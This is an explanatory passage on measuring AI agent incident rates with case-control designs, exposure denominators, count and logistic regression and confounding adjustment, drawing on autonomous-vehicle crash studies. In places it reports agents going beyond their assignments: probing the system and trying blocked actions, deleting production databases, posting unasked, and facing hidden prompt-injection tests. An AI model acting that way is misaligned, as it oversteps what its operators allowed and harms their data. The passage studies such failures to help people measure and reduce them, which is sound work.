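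NASA also tried to measure rates with a telephone survey that asked pilots about safety events and how much they had flown. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) explains that NASA would ideally have drawn a random sample from a list of every flight leg in the period. That was not feasible, so NASA sampled pilots instead. The National Academies committee found that the sample was biased, and that substantial fractions of the answers about events, flight legs and hours were implausibly large. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the reviewers' conclusion that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends.

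A company that runs agents is in a much better position because its scaffold can log every run, which gives it the kind of list that NASA needed.

### Sampling ordinary runs

Run logs rarely have a column for each design feature. An analyst may have to work out from configuration files which credentials an agent had during a run, and doing this for 200,000 runs is impractical. Epidemiologists handle this problem with case-control studies. The analyst takes all the runs with an incident (the cases) and a random sample of runs without one (the controls), then compares how common the feature is in each group.

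Say the analyst has 40 incidents and samples 400 ordinary runs. The agent had broad write permission, meaning that it could change far more data than its task required, in 28 of the incidents and 120 of the ordinary runs:

- odds of broad permission among incidents: 28 / 12 = 2.33
- odds of broad permission among ordinary runs: 120 / 280 = 0.43
- odds ratio: 2.33 / 0.43 = 5.4

Broad permission was present in 70% of the incidents but only 30% of the 400 ordinary runs used as controls, so it is associated with incidents. The incident data alone could not establish this, because there would be no association if 70% of ordinary runs also had broad permission.

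Sampling works here because it shrinks both groups of ordinary runs by the same factor. If the 400 controls are one run in 500, they represent about 60,000 runs with broad permission and 140,000 without. The incident rate is then 4.7 per 10,000 runs with broad permission (28 / 60,000) and 0.86 per 10,000 without (12 / 140,000), and the ratio is again 5.4. An analyst who doesn't know the sampling fraction can still estimate the ratio but not the two rates.

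The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is the square root of 1/28 + 1/12 + 1/120 + 1/280, which is 0.36. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 5.4 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 11.1. The interval is wide mostly because there were only 12 incidents without broad permission. Checking all 200,000 runs would narrow it only to about 2.8 to 10.7, so checking a sample saves the company nearly all the work and loses almost no precision.

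The controls have to come from the same pool of runs that produced the incidents. If all the incidents happened in production but the sample includes test runs, where engineers grant broad permissions freely, broad permissions will look safer than they are. Old logs may also be gone by the time a study starts. One solution is to save ten random runs from the same day whenever an incident occurs, which would produce 400 controls for 40 incidents. The analyst should then compare each incident with its own ten controls, which also prevents a change of model halfway through the year from distorting the result.

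Controls account for exposure but not for selective reporting. Suppose people report 80% of incidents involving agents with broad permission, because these tend to be spectacular, and 40% of the rest. The true numbers of incidents are then 35 and 30, and correcting for this lowers the odds ratio from 5.4 to 2.7. The odds ratio may also be confounded, since teams may give broad permission to agents that do riskier work.

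### Comparing crashes with crashes

Some studies use case-control statistics without sampling any ordinary activity. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same location or a similar one nearby, also taking account of road type, day of the week and time of day. They then used regression to look for characteristics that distinguished the automated crash from its five matches. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% interval 2.6 to 10.8) and 1.99 for turning (1.4 to 2.8).

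In Abdel-Aty and Ding's study, the odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk means that those hours make up a larger share of the automated crashes than of the matched human ones. It does not mean that an automated car is five times as likely as a human driver to crash at dusk, because both the cases and the controls are crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge this, writing that they want to compare the characteristics of crashes "rather than comparing accidents and non-accidents". If two fleets were equally safe at all hours, but one drove 20% of its miles at dusk and the other 5%, their crashes would give an odds ratio of (0.20/0.80) / (0.05/0.95), or 4.75. Matching on the time of day should remove some of this difference, but nobody can tell how much without data on ordinary driving.

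For the same reason, the study cannot support its more general claim that automated vehicles are less likely to crash than human drivers in most similar scenarios. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with agents by comparing the incidents of those with and without approval. This would show whether approval is associated with different kinds of incidents, but not whether it is associated with fewer of them.

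Selective reporting probably affects the results too. Operators of automated vehicles have to report even minor scrapes, while the data on human-driven crashes come from state records based on police reports. Including more minor crashes lowers the share that are fatal, however safe the cars are, so the odds ratio of 0.097 for a fatal crash does not by itself show that automated vehicles are much safer.

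### Crashes per mile

Dividing crashes by miles driven adjusts for exposure, but the resulting rates are comparable only if they count the same types of crash. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, calculated that test vehicles had driven 42,017 miles per crash, against about 500,000 for conventional cars, which implies a crash rate about 12 times higher. But Teoh and Kidd (2017), cited by Abdel-Aty and Ding, found 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Google's self-driving cars in Mountain View, against 6.06 for human drivers. The two studies covered different companies and years, but differences in the types of crash they counted probably explain much of the disagreement. Goodall (2023) argues that a meaningful comparison requires consistent definitions of both crashes and exposure.

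Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads in which a car's automation was engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). A naive comparison would have counted the other 78% against the automated cars, while leaving out similar crashes between human drivers because they would never have entered the data.

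The IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no one else had published their mileage. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the difference ranges from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, since Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and the average human rate would produce about two crashes over that distance.

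Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on the police or on a researcher's reading of a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. Claims and police-reportable crashes are different outcomes, so the percentages need not match, but both are lower for Waymo. Together they are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less in the places where they drive, though this evidence doesn't extend to other companies' cars.

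Even an accurate mileage total may be a poor measure of exposure, because some miles are more dangerous than others. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives an example from San Francisco. One automated fleet did its early testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser areas, and the expected human crash rate where it drove was over 30% above that average.

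For agents, the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose the company's 20,000 runs with approval averaged 10 tool calls each and its 40,000 runs without approval averaged 25:

- with approval: 4 / 200,000 = 2 incidents per 100,000 calls
- without approval: 12 / 1,000,000 = 1.2 incidents per 100,000 calls
- rate ratio per call: 1.67

Approval looks helpful per run but harmful per call. The right unit depends on why the runs are shorter. If the teams with approval have smaller tasks, the rate per run makes approval look better than it is, and the rate per call is fairer. If approval makes the agent do the same task in fewer steps, that is part of its benefit, and the rate per call leaves it out. The company could avoid some of this difficulty by counting tasks of a similar size.

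### When nobody publishes the mileage

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) sought to learn about operators that publish no mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in federal reports on vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS) to the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human crashes, depending on the definition of a reportable crash. This seems to contradict the odds ratio of 1.99 for turning, but Jang points out that the two studies define their groups differently and ask different questions, and he doesn't try to reconcile them. He presents his results as differences in the mix of crashes, not as rates.

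Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which uses one kind of crash as a proxy for mileage. A car that gets hit from behind often just happened to be there, so the number of times a fleet is hit should be roughly proportional to how much it drives. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang compared how often automated cars hit another car with how often they were hit. The ratio of hitting to being hit is 1 for human drivers and was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23) for driverless cars.

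Scanlon and colleagues think the method is probably unsuitable for automated driving, because the software controls the whole drive and may change how often other vehicles hit the car. The method assumes that this rate stays the same, which is wrong at least for Waymo. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. From those rates, the method would estimate a ratio of 0.09 / 0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's estimate, while the true rate ratio for rear-ending another vehicle is 0.09. The method therefore gave the right direction in this case but understated the benefit. Applying it to agents would require a type of failure that the design feature cannot affect, such as a crash of the hosting service, and the company would have to check that the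 feature has no effect on it.

In the federal reports, operators' reporting and towing practices can also be mistaken for properties of the system. If an analyst selects driverless crashes by keeping only those with "none" entered as the type of driver, 455 of the 456 crashes are Waymo's, because its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator instead. Towing can misrepresent how serious a crash was, because operators often retrieve a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A tow truck took away only the automated car in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed a tow in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, none of the driverless cars' serious crashes is a reversing crash.

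### What reporting rules ask for

California's rules for test vehicles produce both crash counts and the exposure data needed to turn them into rates. Jang's data come from the federal Standing General Order, which, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, requires operators to report crashes above certain thresholds but not mileage, hours of operation or any other measure of exposure. As a result, years of compulsory federal reporting have produced very few crash rates, despite thousands of crash reports.

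A regulator who wanted incident rates for agents would have to require run counts along with incident reports. A single total for each product would not be enough to evaluate a design feature. If a coding agent made 10 million runs last year, and users could switch approval on or off, the regulator would need to know how many runs had it on. These counts would be much easier for developers to collect than miles driven by type of road are for carmakers, because the scaffold already has the setting when the run begins.

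### What a catalogue is still good for

A single well-documented record can prove that a failure is possible, which is enough for some decisions. For example, an engineer can decide not to keep a database's only backups on the same volume as the database without knowing the incident rate.

A catalogue can also show what a set of safety tests leaves out. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its incidents with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool. The registry has 92 safety failures in which no attacker supplied a trigger, 87 of them with real harm, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a production database without being attacked. This comparison doesn't need a denominator, because it concerns only whether the tests cover a kind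 of failure at all, but it doesn't show how many tests of each kind a company should run.

Catalogues can also help people think of risks before they launch a product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that describes products and past incidents with the same features, such as the technology, the users and the setting, and then ranks 2,034 incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model rated the system's recommendations above those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons, but a language model also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, which weakens this evidence. More encouragingly, the 21 people in a user study considered a broader range of risks when they used the system and relied more on past incidents to justify their judgments.

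RiskLens also rates the likelihood of each risk, meaning how plausible a similar failure seems in the new product. Users can adjust this rating as they learn more about the product, but they should not use it as an incident rate in a risk calculation.

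## Regression from design features to incident rates

Suppose the company has defined an incident, counted its runs, and wants to compare the incident rates for broad and narrow credentials. Broad credentials open every database a team owns, while narrow credentials open only the database that the task needs. Last year its agents had 12 incidents in 40,000 runs with broad credentials and 3 incidents in 30,000 runs with narrow credentials. The rates are 3 and 1 per 10,000 runs, so the rate ratio is 3.0.

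To include other features, such as approval steps and the number of tools, the analyst fits a regression to a table with one row for each group of runs with the same design. Each row lists the design features, the number of runs and the number of incidents.

### A model for counts

The usual starting point is Poisson regression, which assumes that

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + log(runs)

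Each x is a design feature. A yes/no feature such as broad credentials takes the value 1 or 0, and a count such as the number of tools enters as a number. The software looks for the values of a and the b's that make the observed counts most probable.

With only one feature, we can find a and b by hand. For narrow credentials x is 0, so log(3) = a + log(30,000), which gives a = −9.21, the logarithm of 1 in 10,000. For broad credentials x is 1, so log(12) = −9.21 + b + log(40,000), which gives b = 1.10. Since exp(1.10) = 3.0, the incident rate with broad credentials is 3 times the rate with narrow ones. In general, exp(a) is the incident rate when every feature is 0, and exp(b) is the rate ratio for a feature, or for one more unit of it if the feature is numeric. If exp(b) were 1.05 for each additional tool, ten more tools would multiply the rate by 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63.

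The term log(runs) is called the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, because the model assumes that twice as many runs with the same design will produce twice as many incidents. Moving the offset to the left-hand side gives log(expected incidents / runs), so the model describes incident rates. Without the offset, the estimated ratio would be 12 / 3 = 4, partly because the agents with narrow credentials made 10,000 fewer runs.

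The standard error of b is √(1/12 + 1/3), or 0.65. This gives a 95% interval for the rate ratio of about 0.85 to 10.6. The number of runs does not appear in this formula, so the interval would be just as wide if the company had made ten times as many runs of each kind and had the same 15 incidents.

These figures are compatible with broad credentials making incidents anywhere from slightly rarer to ten times as frequent. If credentials made no difference, 12 or more of the 15 incidents would still fall among the broad-credential runs about 6% of the time. The company has a reason to suspect broad credentials, and if narrowing them is easy, that may be reason enough to do it. But the figures are too uncertain to support telling customers that narrow credentials cut incidents by two thirds. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for missing reports or other differences between the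 two sets of runs.

### Counts that vary too much

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Suppose the company's teams all make the same number of runs, share the same underlying incident rate, and average 4 incidents a year. The standard deviation is then 2, and fewer than 1% of teams will have more than 9 incidents. But real teams differ in ways the table leaves out. One team's agent works on tidy new code and another's on a ten-year-old billing system, so several teams may have no incidents while one has 15. Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion. In a Poisson model, the 15 incidents would count as strong evidence against whatever design that team happened to use, and the intervals would be too narrow.

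A negative binomial model allows each row its own underlying rate, scattered around the rate that its features predict. The variance becomes

variance = mean + α × mean²

With α = 0.5 and a mean of 4, the variance is 12 instead of 4. With α = 0, the model is Poisson again. A simpler correction keeps the Poisson estimates and multiplies their standard errors by the square root of the ratio of the actual variance to the Poisson variance. If the company's counts had twice the variance a Poisson model allows, the interval for credentials would widen to about 0.5 to 18. To check this, the company needs a separate count for each team, because the two totals don't show how much the teams' counts vary.

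*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a well-known list of security risks against incident records. It uses a negative binomial model because incident counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, and it corrects for errors by the classifier that sorted the incidents. In one category, only about 13% of the classifier's labels were right, so the corrected rate for that category is very uncertain.

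By contrast, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of their monthly self-driving incidents was only 1.2 times the mean, and a negative binomial model fitted hardly any better than a Poisson one. This is weak evidence that the underlying incident rate was similar across months. There were no incidents in 57% of months and never more than 4 in a month, and with counts that small, even an α of 0.5 raises the variance by less than a third above that of a Poisson model. In their model, incidents per month, not per mile, also rose by an estimated 44% about every 37 months.

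### A model for single runs

If the company's table has one row for each run, the outcome is yes or no, and the usual model is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the run has an incident, and exp(b) is an odds ratio, which for the credentials example is again 3.0. The model needs no offset because every row is one run. Working run by run also lets the model include things that vary between runs, such as the task or what the agent has done so far.

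Logistic regression also avoids predicting probabilities above 100% when failures are common. *Workerville* (2026) recorded agents behaving unsafely in 16.5% of episodes with no adverse working conditions and 60.1% of episodes with two. If each condition multiplied the probability by the same factor, 1.91, a third condition would raise the probability to 115%. Logistic regression multiplies the odds instead and predicts 81%.

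In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave the same 18 tasks to each of 200 agents built on nine models. They used logistic regression to estimate how curiosity was related to a safety outcome, probing. They called an agent "curious" if it opened a file in its task folder that it had been told the task did not need. "Probing" meant going beyond the assignment, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying something that the environment blocked. After adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had been curious earlier in the task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55).

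That interval is wide for a study with 3,600 completed tasks, 641 of which involved probing. It is probably wide because all the probing came from 72 agents. Once we know that an agent probes, seeing it probe again tells us little more. If every task had the same 18% chance of probing, only about 6 of the 200 agents would have completed 18 tasks without probing, but 128 did.

### Runs that belong together

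A multilevel model, also known as a mixed-effects model, handles this by adding a term for the group that each run belongs to:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

The value of u is the same for all runs in one group, which might be an agent, a task, an AI model or a customer. The regression treats these values as normally distributed around 0 and estimates their standard deviation. A customer with 500 runs and no incidents therefore gets an estimated rate slightly below the average, rather than zero, because 500 runs would usually produce no incidents even at an average rate of 2 or 3 per 10,000.

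Adding u does not make up for having too few groups. If each customer keeps one approval setting all year, the model can only compare customers with each other, so ten customers with 10,000 runs each may be worth little more than ten observations. More runs help a lot if each customer switches approval on for some runs and off for others, because the model can then compare runs from the same customer.

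An alternative is to keep the regression model unchanged and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *AgentS4D* (2026), a set of safety tests for workplace agents, has 328 cases derived from only 76 tasks. To calculate its intervals, it draws 76 tasks at random with replacement, 5,000 times, and includes all of a task's runs each time that task is drawn. Resampling individual runs would have treated variations on one task as independent evidence.

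### When effects do not multiply

In a Poisson regression without extra terms, the effects of features multiply. Say that agents with narrow credentials and an approval step have 1 incident per 10,000 runs, broad credentials multiply the rate by 3, and removing approval multiplies it by 2. The model must then predict 6 per 10,000 for agents with broad credentials and no approval:

| | With approval | Without approval |
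|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | 1 | 2 |
| Broad credentials | 3 | 6 predicted, 12 observed |

If the company observes 12, the two features interact, as disabled approvals and production access may have done in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*. To model this, the analyst adds the term b₃x₁x₂, where x₁x₂ is 1 only when both features are present. Here exp(b₃) is 12 / 6, or 2. The rate ratio for approval is then 0.5 with narrow credentials and 0.25 with broad ones, so a single ratio would be inaccurate for both.

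Even without an interaction between approval and credential scope, approval would prevent more incidents where credentials are broad. If it halves the rate in both groups, it prevents three incidents per 10,000 where credentials are broad (from 6 to 3) and one where they are narrow (from 2 to 1). A company deciding where to assign its reviewers should look at the difference in rates as well as the ratio.

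The combined effect of several conditions can also be smaller than the product of their separate effects. In *Workerville*, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 60.1% with two adverse conditions to 50.3% with three, where multiplying the odds predicts 81%. The rate could not have fallen if every condition made things worse regardless of the others. But only one configuration had all three conditions, so the fall is weak evidence.

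Interactions between the model and the scaffold are especially important because a company may change either one without the other. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions that require tools, with up to three attempts at each. He fitted a multilevel logistic regression with a term u for each question, and it fitted better when each model could have its own scaffold effects. On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 percentage points. Contrary to Starace's prediction, scaffolds did not matter less for more capable models.

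However, the size of the gap depends on how crashed runs are counted. A software defect crashed many of the Opus runs, and Starace got 28 points by excluding them. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14. On the easier questions, excluding the crashed runs shrinks the gap for Opus from 13 points to 3. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of its tools.

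*AgentS4D* reaches a similar conclusion about safety from 20 combinations of scaffold and model, and recommends evaluating the two together. Part of its evidence is that the safest model's results still change with the scaffold. An interaction requires the scaffold's effect to differ between models. That evidence alone would not establish one, because two separate effects that multiply would also make the safest model's results change with the scaffold.

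### The agent-scaling study

The fullest attempt to fit a regression to agent designs is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A later version covers 260 configurations, made from models of three families (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), six benchmarks and five architectures:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins together without checking them
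- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results
- a decentralized team, whose members debate with each other
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and messages between members

All five had the same tools and the same total budget of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. This makes the effect of the number of agents much easier to isolate than in incident data, where the company with the most agents probably also has the biggest budget.

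Kim and colleagues used an ordinary linear regression with 20 parameters to predict the share of benchmark tasks completed. Its effects add up instead of multiplying. The paper's first version called it a mixed-effects model, but its equation has no term for groups. To test it, they repeatedly fitted the model to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth. The predictions explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates (cross-validated R²). A regression with only four parameters, based on the AI model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated therefore added almost nothing to the predictions.

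Each coefficient is the change in the success rate when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. The largest is 0.250, for how well a single agent does on the task. The coefficients for the number of tools and the capability of the model are 0.166 and 0.126. The interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents has a coefficient of −0.236, so extra agents help less on tasks where one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping at about 45% single-agent success, and call this "capability saturation".

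Statistical support for the interaction is weaker than the paper suggests. Its p-value is 0.004 if the 260 configurations are treated as independent, but 0.105 after adjusting for their grouping into six benchmarks. The paper describes capability saturation as its most robust finding and quotes an adjusted p-value of 0.004. In its tables, however, that adjusted value belongs to the main effect of single-agent success, which shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The evidence for the tools coefficient weakens more after adjustment, with the p-value rising from below 0.001 to 0.172, because the number of tools is fixed within each benchmark and the coefficient therefore compares only six benchmarks.

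Chance could also produce part of the interaction. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each configuration, so a single agent could easily score 20 points above its true level. A team would then look worse by comparison, or better if the single agent scored below its true level.

The study's best-known figures are for "error amplification", which was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the text that agents produce as they work, and are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed about 53% of tasks in the study's first version, so no design could fail even twice as often. When Kim and colleagues compare the share of tasks failed, the ratio for teams is about 1.1 to 1.3.

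The equation predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for random choice. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested on one benchmark. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams achieved only 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team was best each time. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent. All three models scored 75 on the capability index, but the equation was fitted to models that scored no higher than 71, so even a small extrapolation led to wrong predictions.

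### What changed between versions

The first version used 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Its equation includes largely the same predictors as the later version's, so comparing the two is instructive.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
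| Efficiency × tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Overhead × tools | −0.141 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Capability squared | 0.256 | 0.000 (not significant) |
| Best architecture picked | 87% | 87% |

The first version's main result was the coefficient of −0.330, which it interpreted as a penalty for inefficient teams on tasks with many tools. The later estimate of −0.096 is well outside the first version's 95% interval of −0.432 to −0.228. The first version also concluded that performance rises at an increasing rate with capability, but that result no longer appears.

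Besides adding two benchmarks, Kim and colleagues rescored the capability index and centred it on its average, so the coefficients are not perfectly comparable. Centring does not change the test of the squared term, so it cannot explain the loss of that term. The overhead × tools effect was still present when they analysed the original four benchmarks separately (−0.162, p < 0.001), but it disappeared when they added the other two.

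An interval of this kind accounts for chance if the equation is right and the new cases resemble the old ones. It does not account for the choice of benchmarks, capability index or interaction terms, which mattered more than chance here. A company that fits one regression to one year of incidents should expect the same, and should at least check whether its main ratio holds when it drops a team from the data or changes how it measures exposure. Oddly, the 87% is the same in both versions, even though so much that it depends on has changed.

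The study also measures only task performance, not harm. An agent that deletes the wrong table on its way to a correct answer counts as a success, and one that stops to ask for permission may count as a failure. Design can affect performance and harm very differently. Starace found that the scaffold had large effects on accuracy, but also cites Gringras (2026), a study of 62,808 evaluations in which scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety once the test format was held constant. The figure of −0.236 is therefore no guide to whether adding a second agent would make database deletions rarer.

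### Predicting failures and preventing them

A regression can be used to predict which agents are likely to have incidents, or to estimate how an agent's incident rate would change if its builder changed the design. Any feature that predicts incidents is acceptable for the first use. For example, if agents with long system prompts have more incidents, an insurer can charge more to cover them. But shortening the prompts might not prevent any incidents, because people may write long prompts for difficult jobs, and the difficulty of the job may be what causes the incidents.

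Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of probing (95% interval 5% to 38%), but only if curiosity causes probing, and they suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But an agent that has misread its instructions might open unneeded files first and then search the rest of the machine. If so, removing those files might only make it search the machine sooner. A monitor that alerts someone when an agent opens an unneeded file could still be useful, because it relies only on the association between curiosity and probing.

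Good predictions are poor evidence that a model has the causes right. Several predictors in Kim and colleagues' study, such as message density and overhead, are measured consequences of the architecture, so adjusting for them can hide part of the architecture's effect. The efficiency measure is calculated from the success rate, so nobody could know it before running the agents.

Experiments that change one thing at a time can give better evidence about causes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into teams of agents and compared each run with the same run without the error. They measured how strongly each agent passed an error on, then combined these responses along the routes that messages take. For example, if the first agent passes on 80% of an error and the second passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% reaches the final answer. Predictions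 made this way had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect on the final answer, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

Yu and colleagues also used the model to decide which agent should receive extra documents, and accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without extra documents. Some of that gain may come from the documents rather than the choice of agent. Their scores also describe only what happens after an error has entered the system. To turn them into an incident rate, a company would need to know how often its agents make such errors and how often a wrong answer does harm.

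## Confounding: when riskier work gets a different design

Companies usually require approval for runs where a mistake would be expensive, so agents that need approval may have more incidents because they do more dangerous work. Suppose a second company had 40,000 agent runs last year, half of them with approval. It labelled a task high-risk if the agent could change live customer data, and low-risk otherwise.

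| | With approval | Without approval | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks | 90 / 18,000 = 50 per 10,000 | 20 / 2,000 = 100 per 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Low-risk tasks | 1 / 2,000 = 5 per 10,000 | 18 / 18,000 = 10 per 10,000 | 0.5 |
| All tasks | 91 / 20,000 = 45.5 per 10,000 | 38 / 20,000 = 19 per 10,000 | 2.4 |

Approval halves the incident rate within each kind of task, but in the totals, runs with approval have more than twice the incident rate of runs without it. This is because 90% of the runs with approval were high-risk, compared with 10% of the others. Without approval, the incident rate for those runs would have been 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 per 10,000, against 19 for the other runs, so their work was 4.8 times as dangerous. Approval halved their rate, so the ratio between the two totals is 4.8 × 0.5 = 2.4.

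Task risk is a confounder because it affects both which runs get approval and how often incidents happen. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. Doctors give a drug to people who are already ill, so people who take it may die more often than people who don't, even if the drug helps.

The 95% interval for the ratio of 2.4 is 1.6 to 3.5, so the company would have statistically significant evidence for the wrong conclusion. Ten times as many runs of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they would only narrow the interval around 2.4.

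### Adding task risk to the regression

The remedy is to give the regression a term for task risk:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × approval + b₂ × high risk + log(runs)

The software would estimate exp(a) as 10 per 10,000, exp(b₁) as 0.5 and exp(b₂) as 10. These three numbers reproduce all four incident counts:

- low-risk, without approval: 18,000 × 0.001 = 18
- low-risk, with approval: 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1
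- high-risk, without approval: 2,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 20
- high-risk, with approval: 18,000 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 90

Without the term for task risk, the estimate of exp(b₁) would be 2.4. With it, the 95% interval for approval is 0.31 to 0.80. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the high-risk tasks, since only one low-risk run with approval had an incident.

The company can make this comparison only because 2,000 high-risk runs went ahead without approval. If it had required approval for all high-risk work, it would have had to estimate the effect of approval from low-risk tasks and assume that approval works equally well on high-risk ones.

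The adjustment also depends on accurate risk labels. Suppose the company mislabels the risk of one run in ten, regardless of whether the run had approval or an incident. The adjusted ratio is then about 1.2 instead of 0.5, so approval again looks slightly harmful. The runs labelled low-risk include 1,800 high-risk runs with approval and only 200 without.

### Likely confounders for agents

Task risk is only one of several factors that could affect both an agent's design and its incidents.

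| Confounder | How it could distort the ratio for approval | Can logs measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task risk | Dangerous work gets approval, so approval looks harmful | Partly, from the request and the credentials and data within reach |
| Model version | Teams drop approval when they get a better model, so approval looks harmful | Yes |
| User skill | Experts switch approval off and also give clearer instructions, so approval looks harmful | Weakly, from past runs and corrections |
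| Deployment date | Approval arrives in the same month as other fixes, so it looks more helpful than it is | Yes |
| Deployer's care for safety | Careful teams require approval and also test their backups, so approval looks more helpful than it is | Rarely |
| Attacker interest | Companies that attract attackers add approval, so it looks harmful | Barely, since logs show only the attacks that someone detected |

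A measure of task risk should use only what the company knew before the run began, because the agent's later commands depend partly on its design. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) similarly estimates how hard a task is before any agent attempts it, using 415,470 outcomes from 17 benchmarks. It found that a model can predict well which attempts will succeed but still estimate difficulty poorly, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that an analyst has adjusted properly for difficulty. Difficulty also differs from risk, since an easy task, such as deleting a live table, can be risky.

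Adjusting for the exact model version is better than adjusting for a benchmark score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. An analyst who adjusted for accuracy would treat the two systems as almost identical.

User skill is harder to measure, since a user who checks an agent's work often may still supervise it poorly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Neither the number of logged checks nor the users' own confidence would have measured oversight well.

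Another approach is to compare runs that share the same confounders. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 515 combinations of a model and a task in which the model succeeded on at least one of three runs and failed on another. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one run failed and another did not. The paper's conclusion that this comparison isolates the causal effect of the agent's behaviour is too strong, because a tool error early in a run, for instance, might cause the agent both to behave unusually and to fail. Still, a company could learn a lot by comparing runs of the same recurring task, on the same model, with and without approval.

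### Adjusting for a mediator

Leaving out task risk gave the wrong answer, but adjusting for everything in the logs can remove the effect that the company wants to measure.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a reviewing agent makes a team of agents safer. The reviewer works by catching errors before other agents build on them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses faulty information, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. It suggests measuring contamination by how often agents retain, use and retract faulty information. Adding these measurements to the regression could hide some of the reviewer's benefit, because reducing contamination is one way the reviewer would make the team safer.

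Say that errors spread in 10% of runs without the reviewer and 2% of runs with it. A run has a 10% chance of an incident if an error spreads and a 0.1% chance otherwise, whether or not there is a reviewer:

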